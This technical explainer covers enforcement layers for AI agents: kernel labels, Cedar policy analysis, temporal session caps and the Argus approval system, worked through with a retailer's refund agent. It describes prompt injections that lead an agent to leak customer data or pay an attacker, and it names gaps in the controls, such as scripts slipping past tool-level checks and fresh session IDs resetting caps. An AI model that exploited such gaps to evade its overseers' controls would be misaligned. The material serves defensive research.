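5. A privileged service loads the contract into the kernel, links it to that process and reads it back to confirm that it is in place.
6. The launcher releases the process. If an earlier step has failed, the process stays blocked.

Holding the process while the service attaches the rules prevents the agent from acting before they take effect.

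#### How the restriction spreads

When a script reads the order data, the kernel puts a mark on the script's process. If the script writes a file, the file gets the mark, and so does any process that later reads it. The mark also passes to child processes and through the common channels that processes use to exchange data. In each case, the receiver's new state is

marked after = (marked before) or (source marked)

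so a mark can spread but ordinary code can't remove it.

The eBPF programs run at the kernel's security hooks. They check for the mark when a process creates a socket, when it connects and each time it sends data. The check on sending is there because a script could open a connection before reading the order data, which a check at the connect hook alone would miss.

The prototype has no list of allowed destinations, so a marked process loses all network access. If the harness reads the script's output through a marked channel, the harness is marked too and can no longer reach its model. The system therefore suits jobs that finish locally after reading sensitive data. Cui and colleagues suggest adding a trusted service that could release checked results, but they haven't built one.

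#### Tests of ContractWarden

Cui and colleagues wrote 19 security tests and ran each one 30 times. The tests covered cases such as marks that pass through files, connections opened before a sensitive read, and failed contract installations. All 570 runs gave the expected result. In each run, the researchers checked both the kernel's response and whether the forbidden effect had occurred, so a log entry alone didn't count as a success.

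A fixed version of ActPlane, run once on each test, fully met 9 of the 19 criteria. This result is a poor basis for ranking ActPlane against ContractWarden, because the tests came from ContractWarden's goals and leave out much of what ActPlane can do, such as enforcing the order of events.

The speed tests used programs that did little except open, read and close files:

| Machine | Workload | Slowdown with ContractWarden | Slowdown with ActPlane |
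|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual | Unrestricted files | 12.0% | 33.4% |
| Virtual | Protected files | 12.9% | 61.0% |
| Virtual | 14 assets | 12.3% | 52.4% |
| Physical | Unrestricted files | 58.3% | 136.9% |
| Physical | Protected files | 61.5% | 170.7% |
| Physical | 14 assets | 35.8% | 179.0% |

The percentages are higher on the physical machine because it reads files much faster, so the same added work takes up a larger share of the time. An agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model should slow down far less, but Cui and colleagues didn't test realistic agent tasks.

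The tests show that the kernel enforces a contract, but they do not show that people will approve good contracts. A person may choose the wrong setting, and no user study has measured how often this happens. Someone who has to confirm 14 settings before every task may also stop reading them, the same fatigue that AWS describes in people who approve actions one at a time.

ContractWarden does not protect files that nobody has declared, which is the opposite of default deny. The ContractWarden paper suggests also running the agent in a container. If the container holds only the declared files, a file that someone forgot to declare is unavailable to the agent instead of unprotected.

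### How Cedar Analysis finds mistakes

An ordinary test of the rules tries one request at a time, so it finds a mistake only if someone thinks of a request that exposes it. Cedar Analysis, which AWS released as open source in June 2025, can check the rules against every possible request at once.

It does this by translating the rules into formulas and passing them to an SMT solver (SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories"). The solver either finds values that make a formula true or proves that none exist. As AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* explains, questions about a policy then become questions about formulas. AWS's articles include these three mistakes:

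| Mistake | Rule, in outline | Question for the solver | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A permit that can never apply | Permit refunds if the customer's tier is Gold and the tier is Platinum | Does any request match? | No |
| A permit that always applies | Permit discounts if the quantity is at least 100 or less than 100 | Does any discount request fail to match? | No |
| A conflict | Permit Gold refunds below $100, forbid Gold and Platinum refunds below $500 | Does any request match the permit but not the forbid? | No |

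In the first rule, the author meant "or". In the third, the forbid rule cancels every refund that the permit rule allows, so the author may have meant to forbid refunds above $500.

The analysis also finds permits that have no effect because another permit already covers them. For example, if the retailer's support team added a permit for Gold customers to receive refunds below $200, nothing would change, because the existing permit allows refunds below $500 for everyone. The extra permit does no harm by itself, but its author probably thought it set a limit.

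#### A condition that widens access

Cedar Analysis can also compare two versions of a policy. In an example from AWS, an agent may give a bulk discount on orders of at least 50 items, unless the order includes a limited-edition product. Somebody then adds a condition to the exception, so that it applies only when the quantity is also above 200. With *q* as the quantity, the two versions are:

old = (*q* ≥ 50) and not (limited edition)

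new = (*q* ≥ 50) and not (limited edition and *q* > 200)

The change looks like a restriction, because extra conditions usually make a rule narrower. Here the condition narrows the exception, so the permit covers more. The solver can establish this with two questions:

1. Does the new version allow anything that the old one refused? The request would need *q* ≥ 50, a limited-edition product and *q* ≤ 200. An order of 73 units satisfies all three, so the answer is yes.
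2. Does the old version allow anything that the new one refuses? The old version allows only orders without limited-edition products, and the new version's exception never applies to those. The answer is no.

| Order | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| 73 ordinary items | Allow | Allow |
| 73 limited-edition items | Deny | Allow |
| 250 limited-edition items | Deny | Deny |

The analysis therefore reports the new version as "more permissive". It would report "less permissive" if the answers were reversed. If both answers are no, the versions are equivalent. If both are yes, each version allows something the other refuses.

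Comparing two versions of a policy is useful even when an edit isn't meant to change what the policy allows. In another of AWS's examples, a photo-sharing service splits one long rule into three shorter ones. One of these forbids access to private files, which also locks owners out of their own private photos. The comparison result is "less permissive". Moving the privacy test into the rule that permits access to public photos makes the two versions equivalent.

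#### How far to trust the analysis

*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) describes mathematical proofs that five of AWS's policy analyses are correct. The analyses check whether a policy denies everything, whether it allows everything, whether two policies are equivalent, whether they have no allowed request in common, and whether one allows every request the other allows. The proofs show that if an analysis reports that a property holds, it holds for every request that fits the schema, and that any counterexample it reports is real.

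The proofs assume that the solver works correctly, and they apply to a version written in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. AWS's production service uses a Rust translation of that version. AWS tests the two against each other every day with random inputs, which is strong evidence that they agree, though weaker than a proof.

The analysis is fast enough to run after every edit. On eight example applications, a typical query took less than 20 ms to generate and less than 40 ms to solve. A demonstration tool found likely mistakes in three of the eight, all of them redundant rules or rules that made others useless. These were Cedar's own published examples, so even people who know the language well can make such mistakes.

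### Checking rules against what people wanted

The typing error that set the refund limit at $5,000 would pass all the general checks, because the rule matches some requests but not others and conflicts with no other rule. Cedar Analysis can prove that the rule allows a $4,000 refund, but only a person can say whether the retailer wanted that.

The solver can help more if someone states the intention separately. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCedar*, do this with floors and ceilings. A floor is a set of requests that the policy must allow, and a ceiling is a set that it must not go beyond:

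floor ⊆ requests the policy allows ⊆ ceiling

If the retailer's ceiling allows only refunds below $500, the solver will reject the mistyped rule and might return a $600 refund as a counterexample. A finance manager who has never read Cedar can easily judge whether that refund should be allowed.

AutoCedar builds the floors and ceilings from small statements, each tied to a sentence in the original requirements. A person or a second model approves each statement before any model writes the policy. If the solver finds a violation, the model writing the policy is told whether it is too strict or too loose and tries again, but it can't change the floors or ceilings.

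Vatsa and colleagues tested this on 200 requirements for which they had correct policies. When a model translated the English directly, 132 of its policies allowed exactly the right requests. With AutoCedar, the same model got 178 right. Three runs didn't finish, and the remaining 19 produced policies that passed every check but were wrong because the approved targets were wrong. In 17 of the 19, the target required the policy to allow something that the correct policy denied. About 9% of the 197 finished policies therefore granted access they shouldn't have, despite a proof that they met their targets.

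Results may be worse with real requirements, because a model wrote the test requirements from precise specifications. Vatsa and colleagues also haven't tested how well human reviewers find errors in the targets. Until somebody does, the person responsible for refunds at the retailer should approve the targets, along with the engineer who set up the gateway.

### Should a model help write the rules?

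Mellafe Zuvic would exclude models from writing the rules entirely, calling it circular to let a model set its own limits. ScopeGate bans approved values that come from a model's output, and the ban covers every part of the policy, even a draft made long before the agent runs. This standard is demanding enough that an engineer would break it by accepting a coding assistant's suggestion for a refund ceiling.

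The other researchers accept a model's help but limit or check its output before it takes effect as a rule. Zheng and colleagues let the agent add only restrictions. Cui and colleagues require a person to confirm each setting, and AutoCedar requires both an approved target and a proof. They can also argue that excluding models leaves gaps where nobody has time to write the rules, as with the 65 medical rules that had no handwritten check.

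The circularity argument is strongest when the model that drafts a rule reads the same untrusted material as the agent. It is weaker when a model translates an administrator's sentence before the agent starts, because an outsider has had no chance to influence that sentence. But Mondl and colleagues also give their model tool descriptions and policy documents, and an operator who does the same should review any that come from outside.

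The remaining concern is unintentional mistakes, but people make them too. None of these studies measured how often people make them when writing the same rules by hand, so there is no good evidence that excluding models would make the rules more accurate.

The retailer could automatically accept a model's proposed policy change if Cedar Analysis proves that it makes the policy less permissive, because such a change can't give the agent any new access, whatever the model had been reading. The retailer could send every other change to a person, along with an example of a request that the change would newly allow. Lists of approved bank accounts should come from the finance department's own records, because Mellafe Zuvic's rule is easy to follow there and a mistake would be expensive.

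In a test where ActPlane enforced rules that a model had written from task descriptions, it interfered with 16% of the tasks that were already safe without enforcement. The retailer would still need a person to review refusals and remove restrictions that block legitimate refunds.

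## Can a rule depend on what the agent did earlier?

The retailer's refund rules apply to each refund separately. A $450 refund on a recent order passes, and so does the next one. An agent stuck in a loop could issue ten of them and pay out $4,500 without breaking a rule.

Data can leave the company in a similar way. Suppose the agent has one tool that looks up customer records and another that sends email, and it needs both for ordinary customer service. A planted instruction could lead the agent to look up a customer's address and then email it to a stranger. A rule that checks only the email can't depend on the earlier lookup.

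People already write many rules of this kind. Zheng and colleagues surveyed coding projects and found that 81% had at least one rule about the order of events or the movement of data. Cedar can't express such rules because it keeps no state between requests.

### Dogwood

In August 2026, AWS released Dogwood, the extension of Cedar that its gateway now accepts. A Dogwood rule can have a second kind of condition, marked "when temporal", that refers to earlier events in the same session. The gateway records up to three events for each tool call:

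| Event | When the gateway records it | What a rule can read |
|---|---|---|
| Request | When it authorizes the call | The arguments |
| Response | When the tool succeeds | The arguments and the result |
| Error | When a rule denies the call or the tool fails | The arguments |

AWS's *Temporal policies* lists the operators that search these events. The retailer could use each of them:

- **formerly within** requires an earlier event. The gateway could permit a refund only if the agent looked up the same order in the last hour.
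- **since within** requires that something has stayed true since an earlier event. The gateway could permit a large refund only if a manager has approved one and no refund has gone through since, so each approval works once.
- **count** limits how often something happens, for example to three emails in ten minutes.
- **sum** adds up an argument, such as the amount of each refund.

A rule can also compare the current request with an earlier result. The retailer could allow an email only if its recipient matches the address that a customer lookup returned. That would block the email to the stranger but still let through a confirmation to the customer.

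According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, the interpreter first evaluates the temporal condition and passes the result to Cedar as one more fact about the request, and Cedar then decides as usual.

### A $2,000 cap on refunds

The retailer decides that the agent may refund at most $2,000 in one session. The rule below adapts an example from AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, with shortened names:

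```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when temporal {
  exists (paid: Long).
    (sum a for (a: Long), (t: Timepoint).
      where (formerly within 24h (
        Action::"refund"::request{ eventResource: resource,
                                   input.amount: a }
        && tp(t)))) == paid
    && paid > 2000
};
```

The innermost part of the rule finds every refund request in this session from the last 24 hours and assigns its amount to *a*. The time point *t* distinguishes the requests, so two refunds of $450 count as $900. The rule then adds the amounts to get *paid* and forbids the refund if *paid* is above 2,000.

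The sum includes the request the gateway is deciding on. AWS's example uses "at least" where this rule uses "more than", so AWS's version would refuse a refund that brings the total to exactly $2,000.

Suppose a customer returns six recent orders in one conversation:

| Refund | Total including this refund | Under $500? | Total above $2,000? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $450 | $450 | Yes | No | Allow |
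| $480 | $930 | Yes | No | Allow |
| $490 | $1,420 | Yes | No | Allow |
| $400 | $1,820 | Yes | No | Allow |
| $180 | $2,000 | Yes | No | Allow |
| $42 | $2,042 | Yes | Yes | Deny |

The last refund is for a broken kettle and is legitimate. A cap doesn't separate legitimate refunds from illegitimate ones, so the retailer needs a way to pass such cases to a person.

The retailer should also test whether a refused refund counts towards later totals. AWS's description of the events suggests that it doesn't. If it did, one refused request for $5,000 would block every later refund in the session.

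#### Why the cap has to be a forbid rule

AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) gives the example of an agent that trades for a bank's clients, with a cap of $60,000 per session. The article writes the cap as a permit rule, alongside another permit rule that allows trades after a recent price lookup. It states that a request proceeds only if all policies permit it, but AWS's documentation gives Cedar's usual logic, in which a request proceeds if at least one permit rule matches and no forbid rule does. A trade above the cap could therefore still pass under the price-lookup rule. A limit belongs in a forbid rule, or in the only permit rule for that action.

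#### What counts as a session

The retailer chooses what counts as a session, for example one customer conversation. Each request carries a session ID, which the gateway combines with the user's identity, so two customers with the same session ID still have separate histories. If the engine has any temporal rules, the gateway rejects requests without a session ID.

A rule can use only events from its own session, and only from the last 24 hours. A new session starts with an empty history and a total of zero. AWS therefore warns that such a limit is not a security control against callers who choose their own session IDs. The retailer should have a service outside the agent's reach assign the session ID when a conversation begins, and reject any other ID.

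Changing a temporal rule also ends every open session. A retailer that edits one at noon resets all the running totals, so quiet hours are a better time to make the change.

The cap applies to each session separately, so the total loss it permits depends on the number of sessions. A daily limit per customer needs a running total that persists across sessions. The payment service could keep that total, and the gateway could look it up the same way it looks up an order's age.

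#### Calls that run at the same time

*Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) explains how a correct decision about a shared total can become outdated. Suppose a customer has received $900 in refunds against a $1,000 daily limit and has two sessions open. Each session requests another $80. The gateway reads $900 both times, calculates a new total of $980 and allows both refunds, which brings the actual total to $1,060. To prevent this, the system that holds the total must check and update it in a single step.

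The same problem can arise within a session if the rule adds up responses instead of requests. InfoQ describes three $2,000 transfers that arrive together under a $5,000 cap. None has finished, so the responses add up to zero and all three go through. If the rule adds up requests, the total reaches $6,000 at the third transfer, and the gateway refuses that transfer.

#### What Dogwood costs

Someone has to store the agent's history, and the rules are only as reliable as that record. The record needs trustworthy timestamps. It also contains customers' data, so the retailer must decide how long to keep it.

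A bigger drawback is that Cedar Analysis can't check temporal conditions, which is why AWS built a separate language instead of adding history to Cedar. The retailer can still run the analysis on its ordinary Cedar rules alone. If those rules never allow a refund of $500 or more, adding the session cap can't change that, because the cap is a forbid rule and forbid rules only take permissions away.

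*LEANGUARD* (2026) provides a different kind of proof for rules about history. Its rules can test whether something was true at the previous event, happened at some earlier point, or has been true since some event. The proofs, which a computer checks when it builds the policy, show that the evaluator gives the right answer for every possible history. They do not rule out errors in the retailer's rules.

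### Labels inside the agent's software

A history of tool calls shows that the agent read a customer record and later sent an email, but not whether the record ended up in the email. Information-flow control tracks this by labeling data and passing the labels on as the data moves.

Three systems from 2025 put similar checks inside the agent's own software. In CaMeL, a model that has read only the user's request writes a short program, and an interpreter runs it. The interpreter records where each value came from and checks this before every tool call. FIDES labels the data in the agent's working memory by how secret and how trustworthy it is, and checks those labels before each call. Progent limits which tools the agent may call and with which arguments, and can update those limits during a task, but it doesn't track data.

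All three check only tool calls, so labels in the agent's software don't follow data that a script moves. Zheng and colleagues therefore moved the labels into the kernel.

A policy in *Sapien* (2026) uses a form of regular expression, a notation for patterns, to describe whole sequences of tool calls that the agent may make. A call may run only if the history plus the new call is the beginning of a permitted sequence. If the retailer permitted only "look up order, refund, email", the agent couldn't send an email straight after the lookup. This is default deny for sequences, so the policy writer has to foresee every legitimate order of steps, although the language has an operator for steps that may interleave.

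### Labels in the kernel

Suppose the retailer's pod contains a file of customer addresses that an administrator has labeled CUSTOMER. The agent runs a script with two processes. Process A reads the file and passes the rows to process B through a pipe, a kernel channel that turns one process's output into another's input. Process B then tries to connect to the courier, which is on the list of allowed destinations.

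| Event | Label on A | Label on the pipe | Label on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reads the file | CUSTOMER | None | None |
| A writes to the pipe | CUSTOMER | CUSTOMER | None |
| B reads from the pipe | CUSTOMER | CUSTOMER | CUSTOMER |
| B calls connect() | CUSTOMER | CUSTOMER | CUSTOMER; the kernel refuses |

A check on addresses alone would have allowed the connection. A check on which process had opened the file would also have allowed it, because process B never opened the file.

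Labels spread like ContractWarden's marks, but an object can carry several labels, and the receiver adds the sender's labels to its own. In ActPlane, each label is one bit in a 64-bit number, so the kernel can combine two sets with a single OR instruction. If CUSTOMER is 01 and PAYROLL is 10, a process that has read a CUSTOMER file and a PAYROLL file carries 11.

A label means that data *may* have arrived. Process B would also get the label if process A had passed on only the number of rows. The kernel can record that B read from the pipe, but it doesn't interpret the bytes.

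The label also has to stay attached to data as it moves through every channel that the agent's programs use. Cui and colleagues' monitor, Agent-Warden, doesn't yet follow data through pipes, but their later ContractWarden passes its marks through common channels between processes. An operator should test each channel with a harmless labelled file and close any that the system doesn't cover.

#### Agent-Warden's four rules

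Agent-Warden shows how little is necessary to follow data through files. It passes labels in four situations:

1. A new process gets the labels of its parent.
2. A file gets the labels of any process that writes to it.
3. A process gets the labels of any file that it reads.
4. A parent gets the labels of a child process that ends.

The fourth rule is deliberately broad, since the parent may never use the child's output. Agent-Warden labels the file itself rather than its name, so the label survives renaming.

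In the main test, an agent's script wrote a file and renamed it, and an unrelated program on the same machine read it later. Langfuse records what an agent's software reports about itself, and its trace stopped at the file. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 30 runs of each version on each of two machines, and added between 0.2% and 3.5% to the running time.

Agent-Warden only observes. It keeps its labels in memory, so they disappear when the machine restarts and can disappear when the machine runs short of memory. A system that used these labels to block actions would need to store them permanently.

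### How ActPlane writes and enforces rules

ActPlane acts on its labels. A rule has a source that creates a label, an operation to watch, an effect, an optional condition called a gate, and a reason to give the agent. The retailer might load these two rules, shown in outline:

```
source CUSTOMER = file "/data/customers.csv"
source AGENT    = exec "harness"

rule keep-customer-data:
  block connect endpoint "*" if CUSTOMER
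    unless target "tool-gateway"
  because "Customer data may go only to the tool gateway."

rule check-before-publishing:
  block exec "publish-report" if AGENT
    unless after exec "check-totals" exits 0
                 since write "/work/returns/**"
  because "Run check-totals again before publishing."
```

The first rule refuses any connection from a process with the CUSTOMER label, except to the gateway. The second uses a gate that lets the agent publish its report only if the checking program has finished successfully since the last change to the returns folder.

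A rule can have one of three effects. "Block" refuses the operation before it happens, "kill" ends the process afterwards, and "notify" only sends the agent a message. As with Tetragon, killing the process may not undo the operation, so "block" is the better choice for data that must not leave.

The second rule matches a program by name, so another program that did the same job would need its own rule. A rule that protects data is more reliable if it names the file and the connection, as the first rule does.

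#### Inherited rules

A policy domain is the set of rules that applies to one process and everything it starts. Domains form a tree, and each inherits from the one above it:

policy(domain) = policy(parent) + rules added here

The retailer's platform team could load the customer-data rule at the top level. The support team could add the publishing rule one level down, and the agent could add a rule at the next level that confines a helper to a single folder. All three rules would apply to the helper.

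A checker in the kernel ensures that rules an agent adds while running can only restrict the agent further. It also rejects any new label that would satisfy an exception in an inherited rule, because the agent could otherwise use that label to bypass the rule without removing it.

#### Labels that only accumulate

ActPlane never removes a label during normal operation, so that later checks can still use the data's history. But a long-running program keeps collecting labels, and each one can add restrictions.

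Suppose the harness reads the output of the address script at nine o'clock. The harness now carries the CUSTOMER label, and so does every process it starts. At noon, another customer asks whether a parcel has arrived. The agent runs a script that sends the courier only a parcel number, but the kernel blocks the connection. As with ContractWarden, the harness also loses access to its model unless the rule exempts the model provider.

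A rule's author can clear its labels in the author's own domain and the domains below it. An agent can't clear labels that belong to inherited rules. Zheng and colleagues also suggest starting fresh processes without the old labels. For the retailer, a trusted launcher could start a new harness for each conversation, so that one customer's data doesn't restrict work for the next.

### The test with 190 traces

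Zheng and colleagues took 38 rules from real coding projects and had a model write five traces, or records of agent work, for each. Two of the five followed the rule (76 traces in total), and three broke it in a tool call, in a script, or inside a file that looked harmless (114 in total). They replayed every trace under five kinds of enforcement and let an agent continue for up to five more steps.

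| Enforcement | Correct outcomes | Violations corrected (of 114) | Compliant traces left alone (of 76) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model judges each tool call | 48.4% | 44 | 48 |
| Text patterns on tool calls | 45.3% | 38 | 48 |
| FIDES | 48.9% | 41 | 52 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 53.7% | 27 | 75 |
| ActPlane | 75.8% | 86 | 58 |

The systems did about equally well on violations in plain tool calls. ActPlane's lead came from the scripts and the harmless-looking files, where the three tool-level systems had little or nothing to inspect. The researchers designed the test to include such cases, so the results show that kernel checks cover them but don't show that ActPlane is better in general. With a different model as the agent and judge, ActPlane scored 77.4%.

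Explanations help the agent return to permitted work but do little for detection. ActPlane detected 77.2% of violations with explanations and 75.4% without. The judge, another language model, counted a violation as corrected only if the agent became aware of it and tried to comply. By that measure, the agent corrected 86 of 88 detected violations after an explanation such as "run the tests first", and 27 of 86 after a bare refusal.

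However, ActPlane interfered with 18 of the 76 compliant traces when it gave explanations and with only one when it didn't. The judge counted any visible warning on a compliant trace as an error, so the version without explanations probably avoided errors by showing no warnings.

#### Speed

With 32 rules loaded, ActPlane added 1.9% to the run time of a replayed agent session and 6.5% to the compile time of the Linux kernel. With 100 rules, the overhead stayed below 8.4%. No rule fired during these tests.

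These figures seem hard to reconcile with the slowdowns of 33% to 179% that ContractWarden's developers measured for ActPlane. The workload probably explains most of the difference. With 100 rules, opening a file took 13.4 microseconds instead of 0.58. That delay will slow a program that only opens and reads files far more than an agent waiting for its model.

#### The safety test with 361 tasks

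A further test used OpenAgentSafety, a set of 361 workplace tasks that ask an agent to do something harmful, such as leaking passwords or altering financial records. Before each task, a model read the description and wrote rules for ActPlane to enforce. Without enforcement, the agent did the harmful thing in 106 tasks. ActPlane stopped it in 78 of these (74%).

In some of the remaining 28, the harm was in the content of a message or file, which ActPlane doesn't evaluate. In others, the agent caused the effect inside a separate service, such as a database, where ActPlane had no hooks. A tool gateway could cover these latter cases if the service accepted requests only from the gateway.

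The test was favourable in that the task description usually named the harmful action, so the model could write a rule against it in advance. The agent would see an instruction planted in a document only after starting work, and a rule written for that task might not cover it.

### Why a deterministic engine still missed violations

ActPlane missed 26 of the 114 violations, even though its engine is deterministic. Most of its errors came from translated rules that were too narrow or too broad. Revising the rules fixed nearly all the missed cases without any change to the engine.

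Suppose the retailer's instruction is "customer data must not leave", but the model that translates it labels only customers.csv. If the returns folder holds a second list of addresses, the kernel will let that list out every time. Because enforcement is deterministic, the mistake is easy to reproduce and fix once someone finds it.

Experts make these mistakes too. AWS's article on the trading agent describes a rule that stops trades after 15 minutes without contact from an adviser, but the printed rule permits trades only when the adviser has not been in contact in the last 15 minutes. The article's cap on trades is also wrong because it adds up a cost field from price lookups instead of from trades. Testing the rules against the article's own list of expected decisions would have exposed both errors.

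### Labels that follow each file

The newest research aims to track data precisely enough that labels don't spread to everything. In *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), an agent that reads a file takes on the file's label because the contents enter its working memory, while a command that merely copies the file changes only the new file's label.

Their example has a secret inventory, a harmless report and an outside website:

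| Command | Label on the report afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | Public | Allow |
| Copy the inventory over the report | Sensitive | Allow |
| Upload the report | Sensitive | Deny |
| Upload a different, public file | Sensitive | Allow |

The first and third commands are identical, and only the label distinguishes them. The fourth would fail in a system that labelled the whole agent.

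One rule also covers any number of copies of the data. A rule about past events has to follow the data from file to file, and Sistla and colleagues point out that it can do this only for a fixed number of steps. AWS allows three temporal operators per policy, so a long chain of copies would be hard to cover in Dogwood.

Tether can't predict what a script will do, so it runs each command on a disposable layer over the real files and holds outgoing requests at a proxy. It then uses the system calls to determine what the command did. If the policy allows all of it, Tether keeps the changes and sends the requests; otherwise it discards them. When a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats this as a flow of data from the first to the second, which can cause false alarms but avoids losing a label.

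The researchers tested a single policy on two sets of coding tasks, changing only the initial labels. Tether blocked every attack in scope, and wrongly blocked 2.3% of harmless runs in one set and 5.0% in the other. "In scope" excludes attacks through databases and background services, which Tether can't follow in detail, and attacks that involve no forbidden movement of data. Tether can refuse interactions with databases and services altogether, but this prevents some useful work.

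AWS has instead extended Dogwood's history to cover more than tool calls. *Strands Box* (Zorz, 2026) describes a sandbox that sends an agent's shell commands, Python code, tool calls and network traffic through four checkpoints with one shared history. A rule can then block web requests after the agent has read a file of customer data, whichever program read it. NVIDIA may follow, since *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) gives a path to temporal rules as one reason for adopting Cedar.

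Strands Box is still a preview that runs only on Macs, so the retailer couldn't use it on its Linux servers. Its history also omits files that the operator lets the agent access directly, so any file that matters to a rule has to be reachable only through a checkpoint.

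## Does enforcement stay deterministic when a model helps to decide?

The fixed rules in the retailer's kernel and gateway can check facts such as an amount, an address or a label, but not whether a message to a customer is abusive or whether an unlisted website is a sensible place to look up an exchange rate. Some builders therefore put a language model back into the check to decide the cases that the rules can't.

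*MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri et al., 2026) describes a case in which Alice asks her agent to refund Bob $1,500. While looking through her transactions, the agent reads a planted instruction to send $1,500 to Eve. Both transfers use the same tool and the same amount, so a rule about that tool can distinguish them only if someone has listed every legitimate payee beforehand.

Joos and Pradel measured how much a coding agent loses without a model in the check. Their system compares each operation with 60 fixed records, such as permission to run standard system programs, and sends anything unfamiliar to a model. They also tested a version that refused anything unfamiliar:

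| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks solved when not under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.41% | 71.47% |
| Fixed records only | 0% | 8.24% |
| Fixed records and a model | 10.59% | 72.94% |

On average, the model decided only 7.8 of the 28,167 operations in a task, but without it the agent could hardly work. The problem is smaller than the 8.24% suggests, because the fixed records didn't let the agent write to the project it was supposed to repair. A record allowing that would have been easy to add. Joos and Pradel accept that fixed rules may be enough for work that follows a known pattern.

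*NOMOS* (2026) compared a fixed gate with a model that verifies each change, using a set of airline tasks. The gate took 3 microseconds per decision, and with the gate the agent succeeded in all five attempts on 32% of the tasks. With a locally run model as the verifier, that share fell to 16%.

### How Argus turns a request into permissions

Argus, a system by Kashyap and colleagues for open-ended work, holds an agent's operations in the kernel. It uses a model only after several fixed checks have failed to produce a decision.

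Suppose one of the retailer's accountants types this to an agent on a Linux machine: "Add up the refunds in returns.csv and send the total to reports.example." Argus prepares the permissions as follows:

1. A probe at the agent's TLS library copies the text that the agent sends to its model. Argus accepts a passage as the user's request only if it matches something that arrived on the command line, at the terminal or through a channel that the operator configured. Web pages and tool results don't arrive that way, so a planted instruction can't become part of the request.
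2. A model reads the request, and nothing else, and lists the files and hosts it names. For each file, it also lists whether the user wants the agent to read, modify or delete it.
3. Argus discards any file or host that doesn't appear word for word in the request. It also discards a right to modify or delete unless the model can quote the user's words for it.
4. Argus writes the remaining permissions into eBPF maps. It adds the agent's working folder, where the agent may read and change every file, and the operator's list of trusted hosts, such as a package registry.

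The third step, the word-for-word check, catches invented permissions but not every misreading. If the user wrote "Do not edit config.yaml" and the model overlooked "not", it could quote "edit config.yaml" as permission, and the check would accept the quote because those words appear in the request. The model's instructions warn against this mistake.

### What the kernel settles and what it holds

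Argus holds operations that can affect something beyond the agent's own work: sending data, changing files outside the working folder, and deleting files that existed before the session. Other operations, such as reading a file, go ahead immediately, and Argus may examine them afterwards. For the accountant's request, the decisions might be:

| Operation | How Argus decides | Result |
|---|---|---|
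| Read returns.csv | It doesn't hold reads | Allow |
| Write totals.txt in the working folder | Kernel lookup | Allow |
| Download a package from the registry | Kernel lookup, using the operator's list | Allow |
| Send the total to reports.example | Kernel lookup, using the request | Allow |
| Stop a process that doesn't belong to the agent | Fixed rule in the kernel | Refuse |
| Contact an exchange-rate service that nobody named | No lookup succeeds, so a model decides | Either |

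The kernel identifies files by internal numbers, so renaming a file doesn't change its permissions. If a lookup finds nothing, the approver tries again outside the kernel. It compares the file's name with the request, follows any links to the real file, and checks whether an unfamiliar address belongs to an allowed host.

Argus also labels any process that has read a sensitive file, such as a password store. A labelled process may send data freely only to hosts the user named. It needs the model's approval to send data to a host on the operator's trusted list.

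### One approval for one operation

The model that makes these decisions, called the auditor, is separate from the agent. It receives a structured record with the user's request, the operation, the chain of programs behind it and any sensitive files they have read. Its instructions are to treat any text in the record requesting approval as a sign of an attack. It answers yes or no and gives its confidence from 0 to 1. Argus allows the operation only if the answer is yes with a confidence of at least 0.7. The confidence is the model's own estimate, so 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of such answers are right.

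Kashyap and colleagues limit what an approval can do because the auditor may be wrong. Argus can add a lasting entry to the kernel's map when a fixed check finds a permission, but when the auditor approves an operation, Argus gives the kernel a grant for only that held request. The kernel uses up the grant as the operation goes through, so a mistaken approval of the exchange-rate service never becomes a standing permission in the kernel.

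However, the approver stores the auditor's answers for the rest of the session. If a process with the same label status tries the same operation on the same target, the approver reuses the answer and issues a new grant. A mistake can therefore repeat for that target but not for others. Joos and Pradel's model can extend an approval to a whole folder. This saves time, but it let through 2 of their 340 attacks.

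If no answer arrives in time, Argus ends the waiting process. If the approver stops running, waiting processes stay stopped, so the system fails closed.

When Argus refuses an operation, it kills the process that attempted it and everything that process started, but not the agent. The operation is still waiting at that point, so the kill stops it before it runs. The agent sees that its command failed and can look for another way to finish the task. Ending the whole session would throw away the work so far and let anyone who can plant an instruction stop the agent.

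Argus ends a session after ten such interventions. This limits how often an agent following a planted instruction can retry or test the rules. Ten was the smallest limit tested that no harmless pilot session came close to reaching.

### The ORBIT benchmark

Kashyap and colleagues built ORBIT to test Argus with agents that run real commands. It has 43 harmless scenarios and 126 attack scenarios in nine groups. A successful attack leaves a distinctive trace, such as a particular file, and the benchmark checks for that trace instead of relying on Argus's alerts. The researchers ran each scenario five times and counted an attack as successful if it worked even once.

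| Agent's model | Attacks that succeeded, without → with Argus | Harmless runs with a false alarm | User's tasks completed, without → with Argus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% → 38.9% | 0.0% | 98.4% → 98.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% → 27.9% | 4.7% | 100.0% → 98.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% → 0.0% | 0.0% | 96.8% → 96.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% → 36.9% | 27.9% | 98.4% → 97.6% |

With Argus, 74.1% of attacks failed on average, ranging from 61.1% for GPT-5.1 to 100% for Claude Opus 4.7. These figures include attacks that the agent itself refused to carry out. Without Argus, 45.5% failed on average, so Argus added 28.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1 is a better test of Argus than Claude Opus 4.7, because GPT-5.1 followed nearly every planted instruction and Claude Opus 4.7 needed little help.

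Judging by the results for each group, GPT-5.1's total of 38.9% covers all 126 attacks, while the other totals in that column cover only 111. On those 111, 55.9% of the attacks on GPT-5.1 failed with Argus, compared with 61.1% of all 126.

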